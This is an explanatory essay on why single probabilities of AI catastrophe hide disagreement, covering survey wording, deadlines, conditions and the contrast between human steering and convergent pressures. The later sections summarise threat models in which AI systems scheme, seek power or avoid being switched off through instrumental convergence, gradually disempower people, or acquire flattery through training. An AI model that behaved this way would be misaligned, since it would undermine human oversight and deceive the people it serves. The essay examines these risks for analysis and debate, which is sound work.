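# How a single probability can hide disagreement about AI outcomes

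## What one probability about AI outcomes says

People who forecast how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will turn out often state their view as a single probability. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at greater than 10%. A few months earlier, the median member of a standing panel of experts gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe (one that kills about a tenth of the world's people or more) by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that figure alongside a median forecast of 6% from four leading AI models for much the same event.

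Other people put the hopeful side first and say that AI is more likely than not to go fine. Two people who give the same number may still disagree, though they will usually assume that they don't. One may expect governments and companies to handle the technology well, while the other thinks it will turn out tolerably whatever anyone does. They may also mean different futures by "fine".

### Hubinger's figure

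Hubinger was replying to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and who wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger answered that Coxon was correct and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," in a post that Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reprinted. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

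Coxon's post had drawn over 110 million views by 9 September, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and GDN Online put Hubinger's reply at more than 10 million. Many readers thought the reply was a gaffe, or fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that the two posts had shocked her. Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* reported that Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to Keir Starmer, had cited Hubinger in a letter calling for a new multinational treaty on AI.

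Despite all that attention, the public got an event, a deadline and a number, but at most an outline of the mechanism, meaning the causal route by which a person expects an outcome to come about. Hubinger called the risk from present models low and said the worry was AI building smarter versions of itself, but, as GDN Online noted, he did not explain how such systems would go on to kill everyone.

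### Credences and the events they are about

Hubinger's 10% is a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. It is not a frequency, because we have no set of past civilisations in which to count extinctions. Credences are often explained through betting. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in an event would think 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. This test is awkward for extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the dollar. Credences are also explained through calibration. If a person is well calibrated, about six in ten of the claims they give 60% turn out to be true.

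The public may take such a probability to be firmer than it is. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, complained that most non-technical people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic assume that an expert has estimated it. Gold objected that no field has a track record of predicting such events and that the figure rests mostly on prior opinion and judgement. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, puts the risk at 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". Scribner (2026) quotes his remark in *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

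Gold wants people at AI companies to stop publishing these probabilities. That seems stronger than the complaint supports, because Gold also grants that credences can help people compare beliefs and revise them when new information arrives. But comparing only the overall probabilities is a poor way to compare beliefs.

A single probability can hide disagreement partly because people apply it to different outcome events. An outcome event is exactly what a probability is about, including its deadline and any conditions. Hubinger's event is the death of all humans from AI within ten years. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses "the probability of x-risk" to mean only the probability of extinction by AI. The informal name for all such figures is p(doom), but some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include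 the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. The event can also change when others repeat someone's figure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and the Forecasting Research Institute later cited this as a 25% chance of human extinction.

Subtracting a person's p(doom) from 100% doesn't give their probability that AI goes fine. If they put extinction at 10%, the other 90% covers every future without extinction, including many that hardly anybody would call fine.

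### How one person arrives at a total

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming another is true. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports conditional probabilities from the expert panel behind the 2% figure. The median expert gave an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 a 1% chance if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and a 5% chance if it is rapid.

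Conditional probabilities and totals fit together by a simple rule. Take any condition S that either holds or fails. Every future that goes fine is then either a fine future in which S holds or a fine future in which S fails, and never both. The probability of the former is the probability of S multiplied by the probability of a fine outcome given S, and the probability of the latter has the same form. Adding them gives the law of total probability:

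P(fine) = P(S) × P(fine given S) + P(not S) × P(fine given not S)

The total is a weighted average of the two conditional probabilities, so it lies between them, or equals both if they are the same.

Let S be the claim that human steering is effective, meaning that deliberate choices by people and institutions change how AI turns out. If S is false, other forces, such as commercial competition, determine the outcome. Three imaginary forecasters, A, B and C, agree on the deadline and on what S and "fine" mean, so any disagreement between them isn't about wording. Each says that AI has a 60% chance of going fine.

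| Forecaster | P(S) | P(fine given S) | P(fine given not S) | P(fine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.6 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.12 + 0.48 = 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.08 + 0.52 = 0.6 |

A thinks people will probably manage to steer the outcome, that steering nearly always ends well, and that things go badly without it. B doubts people will manage it and thinks steering makes no difference. C also doubts people will manage it, but is somewhat relieved, because C fears concentrated power, and if deliberate choices can decide the future, whoever makes them holds a great deal of power.

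A survey that recorded only the last column would show no disagreement, because all three answers are 60%. If the three learned that steering had failed, A would drop to 15%, B would stay at 60% and C would rise to 65%, a spread of fifty points. If they learned instead that steering had succeeded, A would rise to 90%, B would stay at 60% and C would fall to 40%. The spread would again be fifty points, but with A highest and C lowest.

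Nobody in the example has reasoned badly. With the total fixed at 0.6, the law of total probability is one equation with three unknowns, so infinitely many combinations of beliefs satisfy it. Real forecasters consider many conditions, so they can differ in even more ways.

### Combining routes and combining people

The figure in a headline such as "experts give AI a 60% chance of going fine" is the result of two steps. First, each expert adds up the probabilities of the possible routes to a fine outcome, as A, B and C did. Then somebody pools the experts' totals, which means combining them into one figure, for example by taking the mean or median.

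Pooling hides the differences between people's totals, but publishing every answer restores them. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's post reports that the answers of the four AI models behind the 6% median ranged from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050. The separate probabilities that one person added to reach a total are harder to recover. If the answers of A, B and C were published in full, readers would see only that each gave 60%.

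The post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* covers the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's objections to such numbers. He argues that people with the same p(doom) "may have wildly different models", and that the useful quantity is the probability of doom conditional on what people do. One participant in the post's discussion gives the example of two people who meet at a party, each knowing the average of some list of numbers. Both say "seven" and conclude that they agree, although their lists may have no number in common. Before they spoke, each at least knew that they knew nothing about the other's list.

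A total can still be useful. Another participant in that discussion thinks it reasonable to ask people for their probability of an AI takeover, and would find it strange never to give an overall estimate. The same person also reports constantly thinking about conditional risks, such as the risk if AI systems turn out to scheme (pursue hidden aims while appearing cooperative), the risk if they don't, or the risk if a responsible company has a three-year lead. On this view, the total is worth having as long as the conditional estimates are given with it.

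Asking for the parts separately and then taking the median of each can also mislead. The answers are 90%, 60% and 40% if steering succeeds and 15%, 60% and 65% if it fails, so both medians are 60%. Someone who saw only the medians would infer that the group thinks steering is irrelevant, but only B thinks so.

### When a hidden difference matters

Some differences hidden by a shared probability don't matter. B might have a colleague who also expects a 60% chance of a fine outcome whether or not steering is effective, but who puts P(S) at 0.9 instead of B's 0.2. They disagree sharply about how much control people will have, but neither would change their forecast on learning who was right, as long as both think that control doesn't affect whether things go fine. A hidden difference matters when it changes how people respond to evidence, what they would do, or what they would welcome.

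Evidence is the easiest of these to work through. Suppose the major powers sign a treaty on AI and keep to it. A, B and C all judge this four times as likely if steering is effective as if it is not, and they learn nothing else about the outcome from the news. By Bayes' rule, each multiplies their odds on S by four. A's odds go from 0.6 : 0.4 to 6 : 1, so P(S) rises to about 0.86. B's and C's odds go from 0.2 : 0.8 to 1 : 1, so P(S) rises to 0.5. By the law of total probability, A's forecast then rises to 79%, B's stays at 60% and C's falls to 52.5%, even though all three interpret the news in the same way.

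People often disagree about what a piece of news is evidence of. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* contrasts AI with an asteroid that might hit Earth. Astronomers share one theory of how asteroids move, so each new observation brings their estimates closer together. People who argue about AI disagree about the causal mechanisms themselves, so when a company releases a model that finds many unknown security flaws, one person's estimate of doom may rise while another's falls. The essay argues that ordinary evidence may therefore fail to settle the disagreement in time to be useful for policy. A critic in the essay replies that the world already contains enough evidence about algorithms, economics and geopolitics for an ideal reasoner to overcome any starting opinion. That may well be true of ideal reasoners, but two actual people who both say 10% today may still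 give different numbers after the next piece of news.

As for what people would do, the level of a probability tells them less than how far they could move it. Gowers notes that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, and that sum comes out the same whether the risk began at 5% or at 50%. For the three forecasters, the effect of a change in steering depends on the gap between their two conditional probabilities. One extra percentage point on P(S) adds 0.75 of a point to A's chance of a fine outcome, adds nothing to B's, and takes 0.25 of a point off C's. (This treats the gap as the effect of steering. It might partly reflect something else, for instance that people manage to steer mainly in worlds where AI was easy to handle anyway.)

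The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen makes a related objection in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023). He calls the concept of a probability of doom badly misleading because the outcome depends on choices that people can still make, and he reports hearing staff at AI companies use the term fatalistically. A probability can already include a forecast of those choices, as A's does in P(S), but that doesn't help a listener who hears only "60%". Nine-tenths of A's total comes from futures in which people steer effectively, so a listener who took the number as a reason to stop trying would be giving up the effort that most of the 60% depends on.

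Two people can agree on the probability of every outcome and still disagree about which outcomes are good. Suppose someone gives the same probabilities as A in the table but, unlike A, would be fine with a rich and peaceful future in which humans have permanently lost control over what happens. If that future arrived, that person would think things had gone well, while A would see it as a loss.

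## How the question changes the number

Forecasters A, B and C all answered the same question, with the same deadline and the same meaning of "fine". Real estimates rarely come from such closely matched questions. Whoever asks the question chooses the event, the deadline, any condition, the words for the probability and the form the answer may take, and each of these choices can change the number.

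### Words for probabilities

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, defines "more likely than not" as any probability above 50%, "likely" as 66% or above, and "very likely" as 90% or above. These ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance fits all three. By the IPCC's definition, two people could both say that AI will more likely than not go fine, even if one puts the chance of it going badly at 49% and the other at 1%.

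In conversation, most people would choose a stronger phrase for 95%, so a listener may take "more likely than not" to mean something like 60%. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, used the phrase in this narrower way when they surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard. Their answer options included "60–80% (more likely than not)" and "40–60% (roughly a coin flip)". Their survey therefore classed a credence of 55% as roughly a coin flip, although the IPCC would call it more likely than not.

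In a 2009 experiment by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, 223 volunteers read sentences from an IPCC report and gave the probability they thought each one conveyed. Their answers departed from the IPCC's official definitions of its probability terms, even when they had those definitions to hand. Answers also varied with how good the readers were with numbers and what they already believed about climate change. A larger study by Budescu and colleagues, published in 2014, covered 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers again took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, but they interpreted the phrases more accurately when the numerical range appeared alongside.

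If people read statements about AI in the same way, many readers will take "very likely" to mean a much lower figure than the 95% a writer intended, and readers who already disagree about AI may infer different figures. Stating a number avoids this problem, but the writer still has to specify what the number refers to.

### What Amodei's 25% was about

At an Axios event in September 2025, interviewer Jim VandeHei asked Dario Amodei for his p(doom). Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) explained the term as the probability that AI goes wrong, "specifically that it destroys humanity". Amodei said, "I really hate that term," and instead gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", an outcome that neither of them had defined.

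Journalists then supplied their own definitions. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took "badly" to include existential risks, serious misuse of AI, and threats to the systems society depends on. Windows Central wrote of a 25% chance of "AI dooming us all". Axios repeated the figure in September 2026 and kept Amodei's words, but listed them alongside Hinton's estimate for human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute read the figure as a probability of extinction, which is understandable given what Axios meant by p(doom), but Amodei did not go that far.

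TechRadar also quoted Amodei's other figure, a 75% chance that things go "really, really well". The two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for mediocre or mixed futures. It seems more likely that Amodei, answering quickly on stage, sorted every future into two groups than that he thinks such futures are very unlikely. If so, the 75% includes some fairly disappointing futures.

### How bad the event has to be

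Even researchers who define their events carefully set very different thresholds. The lowest threshold compared here comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing one another's answers and reasons. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk, each rating only those they knew about. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030.

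Saeri and colleagues defined "catastrophic" as, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democratic norms. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level if nobody took further measures against them. Readers who take "catastrophic" to mean extinction will badly misunderstand this result, since a single severe hurricane can do $100 billion of damage. The researchers had first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that every year.

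The same study mentions forecasting tournaments that used a far higher threshold, about 800 million deaths, and produced estimates for 2030 ranging from 0.01% to 0.35%. Some of that gap comes from who answered, since specialists in a risk tend to give higher probabilities than people chosen for their forecasting record. But the death threshold also differs by a factor of 800.

Other researchers have asked about extinction, or about extinction together with disempowerment, where humans survive but permanently lose control over what happens. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 who had recently published at leading AI venues. They also report the results of a 2022 forecasting tournament on extinction, whose participants included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record in earlier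 contests.

| Event caused by AI | Deadline | Who answered | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 2100 | Superforecasters and AI experts, 2022 | Medians of 0.38% and 3% |
| Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Median of 5% |
| Death of about a tenth of humanity or more | 2050 | The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, 2026 | Median of 2% |
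| Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost or comparable harm, from AI with dangerous capabilities | 2030 | Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Mean of 21.5% |

Three of these events are nested if we consider only deaths. Any future in which AI kills everyone is one in which it kills a tenth of humanity, and any future in which it kills a tenth is one in which it kills a million people. If the deadline is the same, a consistent person's probability for each lower threshold must be at least as high as for the one above it. Disempowerment doesn't fit into this order, because humans could permanently lose control without anybody dying. So a person might reasonably give "extinction or disempowerment" a much higher probability than the death of a tenth of humanity, or a much lower one.

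### Four wordings in the 2023 survey

Comparing different studies can't show the effect of wording alone, because the respondents and dates differ too. Grace and colleagues addressed this by giving differently worded questions to randomly chosen groups of their respondents. One group gave a probability that advances in AI would wipe out humanity or cause an equally lasting and "severe disempowerment of the human species". Another group answered the same question with a deadline of 100 years. A third group was asked about these outcomes resulting from human inability to control future advanced AI systems.

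In a broader question, all the respondents were also asked to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The 2024 version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the means and medians.

| Wording | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
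|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "Extremely bad", as one of five outcomes | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

Respondents gave a higher mean probability to extinction caused by people's inability to control AI than to extinction caused by AI advances in general. This is odd because the first event is a case of the second, so it can't be more probable. The difference between the two means is about 2.7 times its standard error, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, and the 2022 survey showed the same pattern. The question about control probably got higher answers because it gave respondents a specific way for things to go wrong, and a danger seems more probable once somebody has described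 how it might happen.

The five-way question produced a lower mean, 9%, although its wording should, if anything, have raised the estimate. "Extremely bad" is at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment, and the question assumed that such capable machines will exist. Respondents who had to divide probability among five outcomes gave the worst one a lower probability, on average, than respondents who considered it alone.

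For the general question, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The half of respondents who answered 5% or less contributed at most 2.5 points to the mean, so the other half must have averaged at least 27%. A large group gave low probabilities and a smaller group gave very high ones, and the standard deviation was 23 points. The mean therefore doesn't describe a typical AI researcher's credence, and a headline that gives only the median leaves out that nearly half of them said 10% or more.

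The distribution doesn't show why the high answers were high. Some of those respondents may have thought extinction likely, while others may have been thinking mostly of disempowerment or counting a milder loss of control as severe. The answers also date from 2023, before most of the AI systems now in use existed.

### Deadlines

A later deadline can only raise a person's probability, but by how much depends on when they expect the danger to come. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance of extinction over ten years, the lower bound of what Hubinger said, would become about 65% over a century (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A 10% chance over a century would be only about 1% per decade. Two people who both say "10%" without giving a deadline could therefore differ about tenfold in the risk they expect per decade.

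People usually expect most of the risk to come around the time AI overtakes humans, rather than to be spread evenly over the years. Their probability of extinction by a given date therefore depends both on how dangerous they think such AI would be and on when they think it will arrive. Someone who expects very capable AI only in the 2060s, and expects it to be deadly, may give the same low probability of extinction by 2035 as someone who expects it next year and thinks it mostly safe. If the deadline were 2100, the first person would give a much higher probability than the second.

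In the 2023 survey, adding "within the next 100 years" to the question left the median at 5% and lowered the mean by less than two points. Respondents may have thought that nearly all the danger falls within that period, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline and given the number they associate with AI and extinction.

### Conditions

Kestin and Soares took the general extinction question from the 2023 survey and added the condition that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", which makes the answer a conditional probability. If we read the condition as meaning that human steering fails, A, B and C would give three different answers, although they agree when the question has no condition.

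The Harvard audience gave far higher answers than the researchers had. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median was in the 40–60% range beforehand and in the range labelled "more likely than not" afterwards. But the condition can't explain the whole gap, because the surveys differed in other ways. The Harvard respondents had chosen to attend a talk on Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, more than two years after the earlier survey. They also chose from seven ranges instead of writing a number. The researchers' median of 5% falls on the border between the two lowest ranges, and unsure respondents may well be drawn to the middle one. Kestin and Soares mention all of these differences but can't separate their effects with the data they have.

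Saeri and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of a condition, because the same experts rated every risk under two scenarios. One was business as usual, in which organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In the other, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The mean probability of catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, and expected severity fell for all 24 risks. But showing experts both scenarios implicitly suggests that the second should get a lower number. Saeri and colleagues also described the efforts only briefly, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. One expert may have pictured light reporting rules while another pictured licences for every large model, so even their conditional probabilities may not have been about the same scenario.

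### The form of the answer

Grace and colleagues also varied the form of the answer. They asked some respondents for the probability that machines would outperform humans at every task within 10, 20 or 40 years, and others for the number of years until that probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Both forms describe the same beliefs, but respondents given fixed years put the 50% point 34 years away, while those given fixed probabilities put it 17 years away.

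Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even bigger difference. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at all tasks by 2047, but didn't reach 50% for all occupations until 2116. It is hard to see how machines could do every task and still be unable to do some jobs for nearly 70 years. But the two questions weren't quite parallel. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about occupations came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

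Grace and colleagues mention a still larger effect, from a study of how college graduates estimate existential risk from AI. When the graduates saw examples of the odds of rare events, they gave much lower estimates, and answers to different versions of the question differed by a factor of nearly a million. This lends some support to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which objected to the framing of the extinction question in the 2023 survey. AI researchers are more used to small numbers than most graduates, so the effect on them was probably smaller, but nobody has shown that it was negligible.

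A survey can also leave out probabilities. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and included an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team answers the title question with "Our survey suggests not". Both this and the 2023 results can be true, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry most about false information, which is already here.

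Saeri and colleagues found a similar split within their own panel. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when experts named the three risks that concerned them most and twentieth when they rated severity.

Questions about policy are even further from asking for a probability. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, about 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity. Concern may well have grown, but respondents in 2023 had to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally, and removing that assumption could by itself change the answers. Readers also can't infer the probability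 someone gives to extinction from their view on a slowdown. A person who gives extinction a 2% chance may want a slowdown to protect jobs, while someone who gives it 20% may oppose one for fear that less careful developers would take the lead.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

One response is to ask a fixed group of people precise questions repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to do this every month for three years. LEAP produced the 2% median for a global catastrophe by 2050. In its first months, the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 people working on AI policy and 60 superforecasters. About 1,400 members of the American public also take part, for comparison.

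LEAP mostly asks for dates, quantities and probabilities that people can check later. In spring 2026, for example, it asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by the evaluator METR. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave a 50% probability of this happening by 2030. The median superforecaster's date was 2028, and the public's was 2037. Panellists also explain their forecasts in writing, and wrote 1.7 million words in the first three rounds.

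In 2025 the institute that runs LEAP misreported one of the panel's first results. It wrote that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer, compresses years of research into days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer. No public statistic could settle whether such a scenario had come true, so the institute had asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. Readers noticed that the 23% was therefore a forecast of a share of votes, and the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

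The share of a panel that someone expects to choose an outcome can be very different from the probability they give that outcome. Suppose one panellist is certain that progress by 2030 will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". Another sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel will choose "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody will. The second panellist's average expected share is also 23%, so both could enter the same number, although they give probabilities of zero and 23% to rapid progress. The expected share is sure to equal the probability only if the panel will be unanimous and right whatever happens.

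The original report had also dropped the words "closest match". A panellist could choose the rapid scenario in 2030 because it fits better than the others, even if AI has cured no cancers.

### What precise wording leaves open

Forecasters can address most of these problems by writing better questions. They use resolution criteria, which are rules set in advance for what counts as the event, by what date it must happen, and who decides. A common test is whether a clairvoyant who can see the whole future could answer the question without asking what it means. "Will AI go fine?" fails this test, while a question about METR's measurements comes much closer to passing. Precise wording also makes mistakes easier to catch. LEAP's readers could find the error because they could compare the reported result with the question the panel had answered.

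Some of the futures people care about most are hard to turn into forecasting questions. Disempowerment is supposed to be permanent, and nobody can confirm permanence by any given date. Saeri and colleagues had to put deaths, money and democratic norms on one scale, and they admit that the levels may not match. They placed irreversible authoritarian rule at the same level as a million deaths, but it might belong closer to a hundred million. A forecaster can avoid such judgements by asking only about deaths, but then the answer leaves out much of what people mean by "going fine".

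Better wording also can't show why people give the answers they do. Saeri and colleagues note that experts rating the same risk may have imagined different ways it could cause the same level of harm. Suppose two experts read a clear question about whether AI will cause more than a million deaths by 2030, and both answer 10%. One is thinking of a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus, and the other of a war in which rival states hand control of their weapons to AI. Any rule for scoring forecasts will give them the same score. But the first expert wants laboratories to screen orders for dangerous DNA and thinks this would remove most of the risk, while the second thinks rivalry would push states into such a war whatever safeguards anyone proposes.

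## Human steering and convergent pressures

The expert who fears a designed virus thinks the outcome depends on human steering, while the expert who fears automated war thinks it depends on convergent pressures. These are forces, such as rivalry between states, that push many different starting points towards similar outcomes whatever particular people choose.

Believing in steering doesn't make someone an optimist, and believing in convergent pressures doesn't make them a pessimist.

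| What decides the outcome | Why it might go fine | Why it might go badly |
|---|---|---|
| Human steering | Researchers learn to control AI, and governments agree on rules and keep to them | A few people use AI to impose a future that most others would hate |
| Convergent pressures | Buyers reject unreliable AI, or capable reasoners arrive at good values | Rivals hand ever more decisions to AI, or AI systems seek power because it serves almost any goal |

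People most often overlook the pessimistic view of steering. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes it as "human non-alignment". If AI gave far more power to people who broadly agree about what is good in today's world, some might choose futures that others would consider catastrophic. Forecaster C had this fear.

### How steering is supposed to work

Technical alignment work tries to control what AI systems aim at. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) begins with getting an AI to follow instructions in situations where it has no real chance of going rogue. The difficulty is being confident that it will behave equally well where it could succeed in going rogue, because nobody can safely test this. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI are working on a similar problem. They reward models for traits such as truthfulness and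 corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) in realistic health, science and education scenarios, then study whether the good behaviour carries over to situations unlike those in training.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future systems. He wrote that, if he had to choose between what Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus would want after long, well-informed reflection and what a median human would want after the same reflection, he would probably pick Claude. Less than a year later, he published his figure of more than 10%.

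Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky expect technical steering to fail. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, so the systems' aims may match the intended ones only in situations that came up in training. They also argue that developers won't get a second attempt if a system is powerful enough to kill everyone. But they predict human extinction only if someone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, and they still think political steering could save us, through an international ban.

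Political steering changes what companies and states can do, or what they gain by doing it. Jacob Tsimerman announced in 2026, just after receiving a Fields Medal, that he would leave mathematical research for AI safety. According to Gowers, Tsimerman readily admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety, especially in the short term, than better mathematical foundations. Sceptics doubt that rival governments would sign such a treaty, or that inspectors could catch a government that broke it. Companies can't easily coordinate on their own either. The newsletter writer Sam (2026) points out in *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices* that the slowdown some leading AI companies have called for would require collusion between competitors that would otherwise be inappropriate.

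Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect human institutions to shape the outcome, but by more ordinary means. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect it to take decades to spread through the economy, because organisations change slowly even when inventions come fast. That would give regulators, courts and companies time to learn from mistakes. They oppose drastic measures to stop superintelligence and would rather make society more resilient. Tsimerman could therefore agree with them that human choices will decide the outcome, but disagree about which choices would help.

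Much of this disagreement is about speed. AI Impacts describes an argument that AI could make events move so fast that people have hardly any relevant choices left, and that a future not shaped by continued human choices would probably be bad by human standards. One counterargument is that AI would also speed up human decision-making. Another, which is essentially Narayanan and Kapoor's view, is that the changes may not be very rapid.

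### Instrumental convergence

Convergent pressures can arise inside a single AI system through instrumental convergence, the tendency of many different final goals to make the same intermediate goals useful. An AI whose goal is to cure a disease and one whose goal is to make money on the stock market would both benefit from more computing power, and neither could finish its work if somebody switched it off.

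This ends in disaster only if several premises are true. The AI must pursue goals that extend well into the future. Those goals must differ enough from ours that it would sacrifice our interests to achieve them. It must be able to gain power despite human resistance, and the gain must be worth the risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares and Yudkowsky work, accepts all of these premises for superintelligence. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) quotes the institute's problem statement, which predicts that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would have reason to act in ways that take power from people and kill them all, whether on purpose or as a by-product of its other plans.

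Some people reject the first premise. Gowers's main argument in a conversation with Yudkowsky recorded in January 2025 was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. He now counts his arguments from that time among the first ones people think of, which already have well-known replies. One such reply is that a chess program makes the moves that a player who wanted to win would make, so it beats its opponent whether or not it wants anything.

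A better objection is that developers train AI for particular goals instead of picking goals at random. Even if power would help with most possible goals, an assistant that cares about staying within its permissions has a reason not to seize extra computing power, however useful it would be. The argument from instrumental convergence therefore depends on whether training produces roughly the goals that developers intend, which technical steering is supposed to ensure. Someone who trusts alignment research can accept that power is useful for most goals and still expect AI to go fine.

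### Competition among firms and states

Competition could lead to a bad outcome even if no AI system ever wanted power. Suppose that companies and states gain an advantage whenever they hand more work and decisions to AI, that those who hold back lose customers or wars, and that nobody can make everyone hold back. Then control will pass to AI systems step by step, even though each decision looks sensible to whoever makes it.

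Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues develop this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They observe that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Governments need citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and firms need them as workers. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, governments and firms no longer need people and lose much of their reason to keep them content. Trouble in one area can spread to another, for example when firms that no longer depend on human workers use their wealth to influence laws.

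The obvious objection is that people make the rules under which companies compete. Nineteenth-century factory owners competed fiercely, but governments still restricted child labour, because a law that binds every factory puts none at a disadvantage. Today people still own the companies and elect many of the governments. Someone who accepts the argument from gradual disempowerment could answer that workers won those laws when factories needed their labour and armies needed their sons. Both sides can therefore agree that people have a good deal of influence now, but disagree about how long it will last and whether people will use it in time.

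### Selection in training

Developers also subject AI systems themselves to selection, and here researchers can measure the pressure. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader or a person scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Traits that nobody meant to reward can also spread. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) showed in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* that the spread of these traits follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait's average value changes under natural selection.

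Let s be the amount of some trait in an output, such as how flattering it is, and let T be the average of s over everything the model might produce. Let ω be the factor by which one training step multiplies an output's probability. The average was E[s] before the step and is E[ωs] afterwards. Because probabilities still add up to 1, the average of ω is 1, so we can write the change as

ΔT = E[ωs] − E[ω] × E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

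The trait becomes more common whenever it goes together with whatever the training step reinforced. Suppose half of a model's answers are flattering, and a training step multiplies the probability of each flattering answer by 1.2 and of every other answer by 0.8. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.1, so flattery rises from 50% to 60% of answers. This would happen even if the grader cared only about accuracy and the flattering answers merely happened to be more accurate. (For traits measured inside the model, the equation has a second term, because the same output may score differently after the step.)

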